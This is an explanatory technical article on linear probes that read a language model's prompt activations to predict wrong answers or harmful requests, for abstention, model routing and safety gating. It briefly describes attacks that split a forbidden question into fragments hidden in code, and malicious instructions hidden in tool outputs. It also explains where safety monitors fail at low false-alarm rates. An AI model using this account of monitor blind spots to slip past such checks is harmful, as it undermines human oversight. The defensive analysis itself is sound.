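# Using Pre-Generation Probes for Abstention, Model Routing and Safety Gating

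## What is a pre-generation probe, and where does it act?

A pre-generation probe is a small classifier that estimates something about a language model's answer before the model has written any of it. It takes numbers that the model computes while processing the user's prompt and outputs a score, such as the probability that the answer will be correct or that the request is harmful. Before the model starts answering, its operator can use that score to decline a question the model would probably get wrong, send it to another model, change how much computation it gets, or block the request. Most of these probes are linear, so they are much smaller than the language models they are used with.

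### The path of a request

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (Gottesman and Geva, 2024) gives the example of the name Napoleon, which is split into "N", "ap" and "oleon". When a request arrives, the serving system (the software that runs the model) splits the prompt into tokens. In a chat product, it also wraps the user's text in a template whose special tokens mark where each turn begins and ends.

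Then comes prefill, the stage in which the model processes the whole prompt. All the prompt tokens are already known, so the hardware can work on them in parallel. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and in each layer an operation called attention mixes information between them. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, set out the arithmetic. For the token at position i, the layer multiplies the token's current vector by three weight matrices and obtains a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. It compares the query with the keys of tokens 1 to i and outputs a weighted average of their values:

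o_i = Σ_{j≤i} a_ij v_j, with a_ij = exp(q_i·k_j / √d) / Σ_{t≤i} exp(q_i·k_t / √d)

where d is the length of the vectors. Both sums stop at i. A token can therefore draw on itself and on everything before it, and on nothing after it. Engineers call this causal attention.

Every later token will need the same keys and values, so the system keeps them in memory, in the key-value cache. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) puts the size of this cache for a model with 70 billion parameters at roughly 320 kibibytes per token, or about 40 gibibytes for a prompt of 128,000 tokens.

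Prefill ends with a probability for each possible first token of the answer. Decoding starts when the system picks one of these tokens. The system feeds that token back through the layers, adds its key and value to the cache, obtains probabilities for the next token, and repeats until the answer is complete. Each step depends on the one before it, so the steps cannot run in parallel, and each step reads the whole cache. Li and colleagues calculate that a 32,000-token answer to that 128,000-token prompt involves reading about 1.5 petabytes of cached data. Kwon and colleagues attribute most of a single request's waiting time to decoding.

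A pre-generation probe acts between prefill and decoding, when the prefill computation is done but decoding can still be avoided. If the score is good, decoding continues from the cache. If it is bad, the system can drop the cache and return a refusal or an "I don't know". Gottesman and Geva also suggest fetching documents and adding them to the prompt when the score is low. The system can also send the query to a different model, but that model must run its own prefill because the cached keys and values were computed with the first model's weights. For harmful requests, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule of this kind at Google DeepMind, in which the system can run a misuse mitigation "instead of naively continuing generation" when the score exceeds a threshold.

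The remaining option is to set the amount of computation. Many current models reason at length before they answer, and the operator can choose how much effort they spend. This choice matters because answer length varies so much between questions. *Scout Before You Route* (Milios and Pal, 2026) found that on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, a single model's output was 11 to 121 times as long at its 90th-percentile problem as at its 10th-percentile problem, depending on the model. *BUDDY* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts computation differently, using a module that picks which layers of a model to run for each input. That module is trained together with the model and chooses again during decoding, so it doesn't meet the definition of a pre-generation probe.

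### What the probe reads

Between layers, a model holds one vector for each token, called the hidden state or activation. Each layer adds its output to this vector and passes the sum on. OPT-13B, a model that Kwon and colleagues use as an example, has 40 layers and hidden states of 5,120 numbers, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens produces 40,000 such vectors. They are short-lived and the key-value cache does not contain them, so a system that runs a probe has to copy the ones it needs during prefill.

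The main design choice is which vectors to copy. The token position is usually prompt-final, meaning the last token or tokens before the answer begins. Causal attention lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the last token's hidden state can combine information from the entire prompt. *LLM Router* (Varshney, Surla and colleagues, 2026), a study from NVIDIA, therefore treats the last token as an upper bound on the information any single prompt position can hold. It also cautions that a probe that predicts success from this vector shows an association but does not establish that the pattern it found causes the model to succeed.

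In a chat model, the prompt-final position usually holds a token from the chat template, such as one of the markers that close the user's turn and open the assistant's, rather than part of the user's message. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster et al., 2026) tried probing at each of the last few template tokens and kept the position that worked best.

The choice of layer is less settled. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) found that early layers predict poorly and that performance levels off around the middle of the network. *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports its best results from the deepest layers of Meta's open model Llama 2 7B. In practice, researchers test several layers on held-out data, or join the vectors from several layers into one input.

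### From hidden state to score

The standard probe is one line of arithmetic:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w·h multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps the total z to the range from 0 to 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88, and a total of −2 gives 0.12. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far along that direction the prompt's hidden state lies.

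Training finds w and b from past outcomes. The researcher runs the model on a few thousand questions, saves a hidden state for each, lets the model answer, and marks the answers right or wrong. A standard fitting procedure (logistic regression) then adjusts w and b until p is high for the questions the model got right and low for the others. The model does not change. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used a simpler method. They set w to the difference between the average hidden state for correctly answered questions and the average for incorrectly answered ones. This took under three minutes on an ordinary processor for 10,000 saved vectors; nearly all of their computing went into running the models to collect the data. As few as 160 labelled questions gave robust performance, and 2,560 worked as well as 48,540.

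The meaning of a probe's score depends on the label the probe was trained to predict. A model that samples its words at random may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Lugoloobi and colleagues therefore collected up to 50 answers per question and trained separate probes for different targets, including the share of correct answers and the correctness of a majority vote. The label for a safety probe usually describes the request, for example as harmful or harmless, so no graded answer is needed. For both kinds of probe, the scores must be calibrated before a p of 0.8 can be taken to mean that 80% of such cases will turn out as predicted.

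### Measuring a probe

Four measures recur in this literature, and an example with ten questions shows how they work. Suppose a probe scores the risk that a model will answer each question wrongly. The model would get four of the questions wrong, and the probe gives those four risk scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. It gives the six questions the model would get right scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05.

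AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. In this example, a positive case is a question the model would get wrong. There are 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one positive and one negative case, and the positive case scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

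The other three measures depend on a cut-off. The false positive rate is the share of negative cases the probe wrongly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of positive cases it misses. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers. The results below are for a system that declines every question with a score above the cut-off.

| Cut-off | False positive rate | False negative rate | Coverage | Accuracy on answered questions |
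|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | – | – | 100% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 0% (0 of 6) | 50% (2 of 4) | 80% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 17% (1 of 6) | 25% (1 of 4) | 60% | 83% |

The AUROC is the same in every row, so it is useful as a summary but less useful for deciding how to deploy a probe. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. Their preferred probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on development data. On the test data, with the false positive rate held at 1%, their best probe detected only 43% of the high-stakes cases.

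### From fine-tuned models to frozen ones

Predicting success from the question alone goes back at least to Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to output P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used the share of correct ones as the target for an extra output at the question's last token. On unseen questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864. On school mathematics problems, which were absent from its training, it reached 0.624. The estimate also changed with context. For an obscure question about a rodeo hall of fame, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia article. But the entire model was fine-tuned along with the new output, so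 the results don't show whether the signal was there beforehand. Later studies froze the model and still found it. Gottesman and Geva read only the hidden states for an entity's name, and their scores correlated at 0.58 to 0.68 with the model's accuracy on questions about that entity, compared with at most 0.32 for the popularity of its Wikipedia page. Ji and colleagues predicted from the last token of a query whether Llama 2 7B would hallucinate (produce plausible but false content), with an average accuracy of 84% over 15 kinds of task. Transfer between tasks was poor here too, and a classifier trained on translation was right about question answering only 37.5% of the time.

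### Three designs, and an alternative

The most direct design puts the probe on the answering model itself, as Lugoloobi et al. and Moreno Cencerrado et al. do. This requires no second model, and the answering model has to run the prefill anyway. However, the operator needs access to the model's internals, which rules out any model available only through a company's API.

In a second design, the probe reads the hidden states of one model, usually a smaller one, to predict whether another will succeed. Varshney and colleagues call the first model the encoder and the second the target. The target can be a closed model, because the probe requires only a record of its past right and wrong answers. Milios and Pal use Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as a "scout" that processes the prompt without generating anything. For each candidate model, one linear probe predicts success and another predicts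 the length of the answer.

The evidence is mixed on whether a probe predicts less accurately when it reads a model other than the target. Ji and colleagues predicted Llama 2's hallucinations slightly less well from the hidden states of Mistral 7B, another open model, than from Llama 2's own (81.0% against 82.6% accuracy on question answering). Varshney and colleagues found that encoders from other model families did as well as the target's own hidden states, and sometimes better. Their strongest encoder was a large model, Qwen3.5-122B, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.91 across eleven targets. Much of the signal may concern how hard a question is for models in general, which a capable encoder can detect. Kadavath and colleagues had already found that the part specific to one model was small. On trivia questions that only one of two models could answer, the first model's average P(IK) was 0.46 for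 the questions that only it got right and 0.41 for those that only the other got right.

The third design, common in safety work, pools over all prompt tokens. The simplest version applies w to every token's hidden state and averages the results. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more flexible version, attention pooling, in which training also determines how much weight each token receives. McKenzie and colleagues compared six ways of combining tokens on Llama 3.3 70B, and the last-token probe did consistently badly. They think this is because high stakes often emerge from the whole conversation. Causal attention allows the last hidden state to contain information from the whole prompt, but doesn't guarantee that it contains what a safety label requires.

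Pooling by averaging can hide one harmful paragraph in a long document, so Kramár and colleagues also tried probes that use the highest-scoring tokens instead. When many requests share an opening, such as a long system prompt, serving systems often reuse the cached keys and values and skip that part of prefill, as Li and colleagues describe. The hidden states for the skipped tokens are not computed for the new request, so a pooling probe has to store its earlier results for those tokens, while a last-token probe does not.

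Pooling works with either choice of model, and Milios and Pal give their scout's probes both the average over all tokens and the last token. These designs all stop reading when the answer starts. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system at Anthropic whose probe also reads the answer. It applies the same linear formula to each new token, and in training they average its scores over a sliding window so that one odd token cannot get a whole exchange flagged. They also use exchange classifiers, separate language models that first judge the prompt alone and then judge the prompt and answer together as the answer appears. They do this because some users scatter a forbidden question in fragments across harmless-looking computer code and ask the model to reassemble it. They found that such attacks often become detectable only after the model has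 begun to respond.

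## How does a probe's score become a decision?

The operator turns a score into a decision by choosing a threshold, and the best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. In the first derivations, we assume that the score p is a true probability because this makes the arithmetic simplest.

### Declining a question

Let p be the probability that the model will answer correctly. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses c points. Answering then earns p − c(1 − p) points on average. Declining earns 0, so the model should answer only if

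p ≥ c/(1 + c)

If the penalty for an error equals the reward for a correct answer (c = 1), the threshold is 0.5. It is 0.75 for c = 3 and 0.9 for c = 9.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes putting the same rule into benchmark instructions, which would state a confidence threshold t and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for each error. (For t = 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it surveyed give no credit for "I don't know". This is equivalent to c = 0 and a threshold of 0, so a model that always guesses gets the best score.

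The ten questions used earlier to explain AUROC show how much the penalty matters. The model would get six of them right. For each question, p is 1 minus the risk score.

| Loss per error (c) | Answer if p is at least | Questions answered | Points with the rule | Points for answering all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 4 | 4 | −6 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 2 | 2 | −30 |

Developers can also train the language model itself to decline, using the same points as its reward. But *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that training with a given penalty gives only one operating point. One earlier project trained a separate model for each penalty. An operator with a probe can change the threshold without retraining anything.

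### Blocking a request

For a safety gate, p is the probability that the request is harmful. Let a be the cost of refusing a harmless request and b the cost of serving a harmful one. Refusing costs (1 − p)·a on average and serving costs p·b, so refusing is cheaper when

p > a/(a + b)

The threshold is 0.5 if serving a harmful request is as bad as refusing a harmless one, and 0.01 if it is as bad as refusing 99 harmless ones. This is the same rule as for abstention, where a is the point given up by declining and b is the loss from an error.

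Few operators can estimate b, so many instead set a limit on false positives and pick the threshold that detects the most harmful requests within that limit. As a compromise between the two approaches, Kramár and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of error rates.

### Choosing between models

A router compares several models, each with its own success probability and cost. Milios and Pal choose the model with the highest value of

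V·p − cost

where V is the value of a correct answer. Suppose V is 1 cent, a weak model has a 0.60 chance of success, a strong one has a 0.85 chance, and the strong one costs 0.2 cents more. Calling the strong model adds 0.25 cents of expected value for 0.2 cents, so it is worth it. If the weak model's chance were 0.70, the gain would be only 0.15 cents and the weak model should answer. The two options break even at 0.65. Raising V shifts more queries to the strong model, so an operator can trade cost against accuracy by changing this one number.

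The timing of the decision affects the cost gap. Suppose the weak model costs 0.05 cents and the strong one costs 0.25. A router that decides before generation runs only one of them, so choosing the strong model costs an extra 0.2 cents. In a cascade, the 0.05 cents have already been spent on the weak model's answer, so escalating costs an extra 0.25 cents, which eliminates the gain in the first example.

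Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, proved that a rule of this form is optimal for two models. The optimal rule escalates when the second model's chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than the cost of calling the second model, expressed on the same scale.

### Why the small model's doubt is not enough

Many cascades use only half of that rule and escalate whenever the small model's confidence is low. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that this works if ranking queries by the small model's confidence gives the same order as ranking them by the gap between the two models' chances of success. The orders match, for example, when the large model is equally likely to succeed on every query. The method fails when the large model is good at only some topics, or when some questions are too hard for both models. If the small model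 has a 0.30 chance of success and the large model has 0.35, the small model's confidence is very low, but escalating would cost 0.2 cents and gain only 0.05 cents.

How often this happens depends on the models and the task. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tested the 1-billion-parameter and 12-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3 on 250 school mathematics problems. Both models were right on 28.4% of the problems, only the large one on 20.0%, only the small one on 8.8%, and neither on 42.8%. A perfect detector of the small model's errors would therefore escalate 62.8% of the problems, and the large model would also get about two-thirds of those wrong.

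Pishehvar and colleagues' signal was the disagreement among ten answers sampled from the small model, so it is not a pre-generation probe. It predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871, but its AUROC for errors that the large model would fix was only 0.734. They also count harmful escalations, which replace a right answer with a wrong one. These made up 4.3% of escalations at the most accurate setting, which escalated 56% of problems. The routed system still got 52.8% right, compared with 48.4% for the large model alone.

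Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, tested a signal available at the end of prefill, the gap in probability between the small model's two most probable options on a multiple-choice question. Its mean AUROC for finding errors that the larger model would fix was 0.705 on topic classification, 0.612 on reading comprehension and 0.510, close to guessing, on a set of knowledge and reasoning questions. The larger models got only 24% to 29% of that last set right, but they could still have fixed some of the small models' errors. A perfect router escalating half the questions would have reached 33% to 36% accuracy, while the confidence-based one reached 20% to 25%. Hossen and colleagues attribute the failure to the small models often being confident when wrong.

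A router can avoid the problem by estimating each model's chance of success separately, as Milios and Pal do. Another option is to train one predictor on the difference between the two models' results. Jitkrittum and colleagues found that this can do much better than confidence alone when the large model is a specialist.

### Two thresholds

A system with a second, more reliable check can accept cases that score below a lower threshold, act on those above an upper threshold, and defer those in between to the second check.

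The costs also determine these two thresholds. Suppose a second classifier costs d per request and is always right. Deferring then costs d, serving costs p·b and refusing costs (1 − p)·a, so deferring is cheapest when

d/b < p < 1 − d/a

With a = 1, b = 9 and d = 0.09, thresholds of 0.01 and 0.91 replace the single threshold of 0.1. The gate serves requests that score below 0.01, refuses those above 0.91 and sends the rest to the second classifier. A larger d or a less accurate second classifier narrows the middle band, which disappears in this example once d reaches 0.9.

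Kramár and colleagues use this rule with a probe on Gemini and a prompted language model as the second classifier. They also tried a simpler version, with a band of equal width on each side of one threshold, but consider it suboptimal. As the example shows, the best band can extend much further on one side than on the other.

For questions, the order is reversed. The small model answers when p is high, a stronger model answers when p is in the middle, and the system declines when p is very low. This fits the pattern Pishehvar and colleagues describe, in which both models solve the easy questions, both fail on the hardest, and escalation helps mainly with those in between.

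### Turning a score into a probability

These thresholds are right only if p is calibrated, and raw probe scores often aren't. A probe with thousands of weights and only a few thousand training examples can fit those examples too closely and then give scores too near 0 or 1 for new cases. A probe built from the difference between two averages, like the one Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used, measures a position along a direction, which is not a probability.

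Platt scaling is a common correction. It takes the probe's total z, before the sigmoid, and fits two numbers A and B on labelled cases that the probe has not seen:

p = sigmoid(A·z + B)

Suppose a probe gives a score of z = 2. The plain sigmoid turns this into 0.88, but only 73% of the held-out cases with that score are positive. Using sigmoid(Az + B) instead, with A = 0.5 and B = 0, gives sigmoid(1), or 0.73. Milios and Pal calibrate their success probes this way. A router needs calibrated probabilities because it compares them across models. If one model's probe were overconfident, the router would send that model queries it can't answer.

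Isotonic regression is more flexible because it can fit any curve that never goes down. Kotte (2026), in *UCCI*, applied it to the uncertainty of a 4-billion-parameter model that extracts camera settings from photo searches. This uncertainty comes from the generated answer, not from the prompt. The average gap between predicted and observed error rates fell from 0.12 to 0.03. Neither method reverses the order of any two cases (as long as A is positive), so a threshold tuned directly on the raw score could split the queries in the same way. Kotte's conclusion that calibration deserves more engineering effort than tuning the threshold is therefore too strong for a single score. Calibration matters when the threshold comes from costs, or when the system compares scores from different probes.

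### Setting the threshold on held-out data

An operator should choose the threshold on data not used to train the probe and measure the result on a third set. Kotte used 22,500 queries for calibration, 15,000 for choosing the threshold and 37,500 for the final test. Choosing the threshold on the test data makes the result look better than it will be in use. Even with separate data, the chosen setting can miss its target, as Milios and Pal found when they fixed V in advance.

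A change in traffic causes larger errors. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set thresholds that flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of the prompts in a similar collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. Thresholds that flagged 1% of the LMSYS-Chat-1M prompts flagged 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat prompts.

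### What a guarantee assumes

Held-out data provides an estimate of the error rate. Conformal risk control goes further and provides a bound. *CARE* (2026), a work on medical summaries, states the theorem in its basic form. The operator needs n labelled calibration cases and a loss between 0 and 1 that never increases as the threshold rises. For abstention, the loss is 1 when the system gives a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. The operator then takes the lowest threshold for which

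(total loss on the calibration cases + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

and the expected loss on the next case is at most α. With 99 calibration questions and α = 5%, the threshold may let through up to four wrong answers, because (4 + 1)/100 = 0.05. With 19 questions it may let through none.

In this form, the bound limits wrong answers as a share of all queries, including those the system declined, so the error rate among the answers users receive can be higher. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model in a cascade that accepts 10 of 100 queries and gets two of them wrong. Its error rate is 20% on the queries it answers, but it adds only 2 percentage points to the risk that the method controls. A larger α also allows more wrong answers, and the paper's main comparisons use an α of 45%.

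The bound is also an average over possible calibration sets and future queries, so results can be worse than the bound for a particular threshold or group of users. It requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the future ones could swap places without changing the statistics. New kinds of traffic and attackers who adapt to the gate break this assumption.

Stricter methods limit the chance of choosing a threshold whose risk exceeds the target. The Learn-Then-Test method, which *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes, tests each candidate threshold against the target risk and corrects for the number of tests. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates how much data is needed to certify a false positive rate. If the operator sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless cases, the chance that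 more than 5% of all harmless cases score higher is at most 0.95^m. This first falls below 5% at m = 59, so it takes 59 cases to certify a false positive rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence. By the same formula, certifying a rate of at most 0.05% takes about 6,000.

Even a certified threshold can fail in use. Gao tested probes on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents encounter malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs. Thresholds certified for a false-alarm rate of at most 10% produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test tasks. If the calibration and test tasks had come from the same distribution, the chance of a rate of 18.7% or higher would have been about 0.2%.

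Gao also stresses that the operator has to decide what counts as one case. If a gate checks an agent ten times during a task, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it will interrupt 40% of harmless tasks.

### Rare harms, and why AUROC hides them

Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, and a gate detects 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless ones. The first two numbers are assumptions, but the third is realistic. Cunningham and colleagues found that Anthropic's full system flagged 0.05% of traffic in a shadow deployment, where a system records its decisions on live traffic without acting on them. Unlike a pre-generation probe, however, that system also reads the answer.

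Ten million requests would include 100 harmful ones, and the gate would catch 95. It would also flag 0.05% of the 9,999,900 harmless requests, or about 5,000. Only 95 of the 5,095 flags, about 2%, would be correct. The same gate looks very different when harmful requests are more common:

| Share of requests that are harmful | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 66% |
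| 1 in 10,000 | 16% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.9% |

In the last row, catching all 100 harmful requests would barely raise the share of flags that are correct, to 2.0%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.001% would raise it to 49%.

Even if a flagged request has only a 1.9% chance of being harmful, the blocking rule favors refusing it when serving a harmful request is more than about 53 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. Otherwise, the operator can use the flag to trigger a second check. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests running checks only at high-value decision points, where attacks make up a larger share of cases. It also recommends reporting the proportion of flags that are correct for a range of plausible shares, because operators rarely know the true one.

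The operator also has to correct p for the rarity of harmful requests before comparing it with a/(a + b). If half of a probe's training examples are harmful and it is well calibrated on them, a score of 0.99 corresponds to odds of 99 to 1 that a request is harmful. When only 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, the same evidence gives odds of 99 to 99,999, or a probability of about 0.1%.

AUROC does not depend on how rare positives are, because it compares one random positive case with one random negative case. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. With attacks in 2% of cases and a threshold set to catch 80% of them, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. With attacks in 0.1% of cases, only 0.4% of its alerts would be correct.

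AUROC also gives almost no weight to thresholds with false positive rates low enough for a safety gate. It is the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against false positive rates from 0 to 100%, and rates below 0.05% make up one two-thousandth of that range. A probe could detect nothing at those rates and still have an AUROC of 0.9995.

Gao's measurements show such a gap. A monitor combining activations with text features had an AUROC of 0.957 for recognising high-stakes prompts, but detected only 64% of them at a threshold certified for 5% false alarms. Part of the shortfall arose because there were only 69 harmless calibration cases, so the threshold had to be strict and flagged just 0.7% of the harmless test prompts. On AgentDojo, a probe that averaged activations over the prompt had an AUROC of 0.92 for individual attempts, but caught none of the 38 successful attacks at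 its 5% threshold.

AUROC and the detection rate at a given false positive budget can even move in opposite directions. In an exploratory test on predicting refusals, Gao trained a probe only for the low end of the false positive range. This lowered AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised the share of refusals detected at the 10% budget from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. A version trained for the 5% budget detected 57% of refusals, compared with 72% for the original probe.

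## Can a model decline the questions it would get wrong?

A language model can get a question wrong because it never learned the fact, because the document supplied with the question doesn't contain the answer, or because the problem is too hard. Declining is the right response in all three cases, but each cause has different signs, so a probe trained to detect one often fails to detect another.

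Many models also say "I don't know" without a probe, so a probe's value is only what it adds to those abstentions, minus the correct answers it discards. To judge that, an operator needs the accuracy at a given coverage and the number of correct answers lost, but few studies report both.

### When the model lacks the fact

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested whether a direction learned from trivia also works on other questions. They used six open models from three families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered 60,000 TriviaQA questions, and the researchers used the results to compute the difference-of-averages direction described earlier. A question's score is its position along this direction, measured from the midpoint between the two averages, so a positive score means the question lies on the "correct" side.

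They then applied the trivia direction to five other sets of questions, without retraining it, and compared it with two simpler baselines. In the first, the model states its confidence from 0 to 100%. The second is a classifier trained on the same trivia results, but without access to the answering model's hidden states. Its only input is a text embedding, a list of numbers that represents the question's meaning and comes from a separate OpenAI model. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

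| Questions | Hidden-state direction | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (used for training) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
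| School mathematics word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On trivia, the text classifier beat the hidden-state direction for five of the six models. A more flexible text classifier, built from decision trees, beat the direction for all six, by 0.03 to 0.11. An operator whose traffic closely resembles the training questions may therefore not need hidden states. Hidden states do better on new subjects, where the text classifier loses much of its accuracy, probably because it has learned which trivia topics a model is bad at. In one exception, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's stated confidence predicted its success on simple sums better than the direction did (0.91 against 0.84).

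A direction can rank questions well on a new subject even when the old threshold fails. For Ministral 8B, the trivia direction had an AUROC of 0.84 on the city questions, but with the trivia threshold its accuracy was only 50%, compared with 77% for a direction and threshold fitted on city questions. The accuracy measure appears to give right and wrong answers equal weight, so guessing scores 50%. For Llama 3.3 70B on simple sums, the figures were 52% and 94%. An operator who moves a probe to a new subject should expect to reset the threshold.

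The study doesn't report accuracy at any given coverage, so it doesn't show how many correct answers an operator would lose. For a rough estimate, suppose a model gets 70% of questions right, a probe has an AUROC of 0.80, and the probe's scores for right and wrong answers follow two normal curves of equal width. Declining the lowest-scoring 20% of questions would raise accuracy on the rest from 70% to about 79%. The model would have answered about a third of the declined questions correctly.

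Even this may overstate the benefit, because part of the AUROC comes from questions the model would have declined anyway. Some of the models answered "I don't know" to some questions, although the prompt pressed them for an answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted these replies as wrong. The replies had the lowest probe scores of all, which supports reading the direction as a measure of confidence. But some wrong answers scored very high. Mistral 7B gave 1892 as the birth year of the writer A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882, and the probe score for this question was among the highest.

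### Confident mistakes

Mistakes like the one about Milne matter most, because nothing in the answer warns the reader. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether a probe on hidden states detects them better than a much simpler signal, the entropy of the first answer token:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over all tokens v that could start the answer. Entropy is near zero when one token has almost all the probability, and high when the probability is spread over many tokens. It is available at the end of prefill, like a pre-generation probe's score, but it needs no training.

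Sadeghi and Becker asked Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B 4,000 factual questions each from the PopQA dataset, with a prompt that allowed "I don't know". For every question, they collected the model's most likely answer and five random samples. When all six answers were wrong, they called the error confident if at least four samples repeated the most likely answer, and uncertain if at most two did. In a third, rare kind of error, the most likely answer was wrong but at least one sample was right.

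The probe, trained to predict whether any of the six answers would be correct, did so better than entropy in all three models. This overall result is less impressive than it looks, because the models themselves declined 57% to 78% of the questions, and these abstentions made up most of the cases with no correct answer. When only wrong answers were considered, the probe was still better in Llama and Gemma, but not clearly so in Qwen. Such a probe could help an operator choose between declining and trying again, since another attempt can only help if the model is able to produce a correct answer.

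Entropy was better at separating uncertain errors from confident ones. A gate that uses entropy therefore catches many uncertain errors but misses many confident ones, which have low entropy, as correct answers do. With a threshold meant to flag about 10% of correct answers, entropy flagged 63% to 88% of uncertain errors but only 22% to 41% of confident ones. The probe also flagged uncertain errors more often than confident ones, by 21 to 32 percentage points. Confident errors outnumbered uncertain ones in two of the models, by 259 to 180 in Llama and 576 to 328 in Gemma.

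Sadeghi and Becker used steering to make the model say "I don't know" more often, rather than having the system decline flagged questions outright. Steering adds a vector to the model's hidden states to change its behaviour. They applied it either to every question or only to those that the probe or the entropy threshold had flagged. Multiplying their percentages by the number of questions gives the gains and losses from each option.

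| Model | Outcome | Steer every question | Steer if the probe flags it | Steer if entropy flags it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Uncertain errors avoided (of 180) | 80 | 52 | 72 |
| Llama | Correct answers lost (of 845) | 63 | 21 | 29 |
| Qwen | Uncertain errors avoided (of 123) | 37 | 31 | 28 |
| Qwen | Correct answers lost (of 472) | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemma | Uncertain errors avoided (of 328) | 60 | 57 | 59 |
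| Gemma | Correct answers lost (of 644) | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Neither gate is better in all three models. In Llama, the entropy gate avoids 20 more uncertain errors than the probe but also loses 8 more correct answers. In Qwen, the probe avoids more uncertain errors and loses fewer correct answers, and in Gemma the two gates are almost equal. Gating reduces the loss of correct answers in Llama and Qwen. But even when steering was applied to every question, it turned only 5%, 4% and 2% of the models' confident errors into abstentions. An operator worried about confident factual mistakes would need some other check, such as looking the answer up.

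### When the context lacks the answer

Many applications ask the model to answer from a document it is given. The probe then has to detect whether the document contains the answer. Whether it does depends on the document and the question, so the task is less tied to what a particular model has memorised.

Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, compared four ways of making this judgment with Qwen2.5-7B. They used four datasets with human labels for whether the passage answers the question: SQuAD 2.0, RepLiQA and two versions of MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. The simplest method asks the model whether the passage is sufficient. The second is a probe whose direction is the difference between the average hidden states for sufficient and insufficient passages. The other two train part of the system to give the verdict: a small network that edits the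 model's hidden states, or LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. (Luo and colleagues call the editing network a "probe" and the mean difference a "direction". Only the second is a probe in the sense used here.)

| Method | Accuracy on the dataset it was trained on | Accuracy on other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 71.3% (no training) | 71.3% (no training) |
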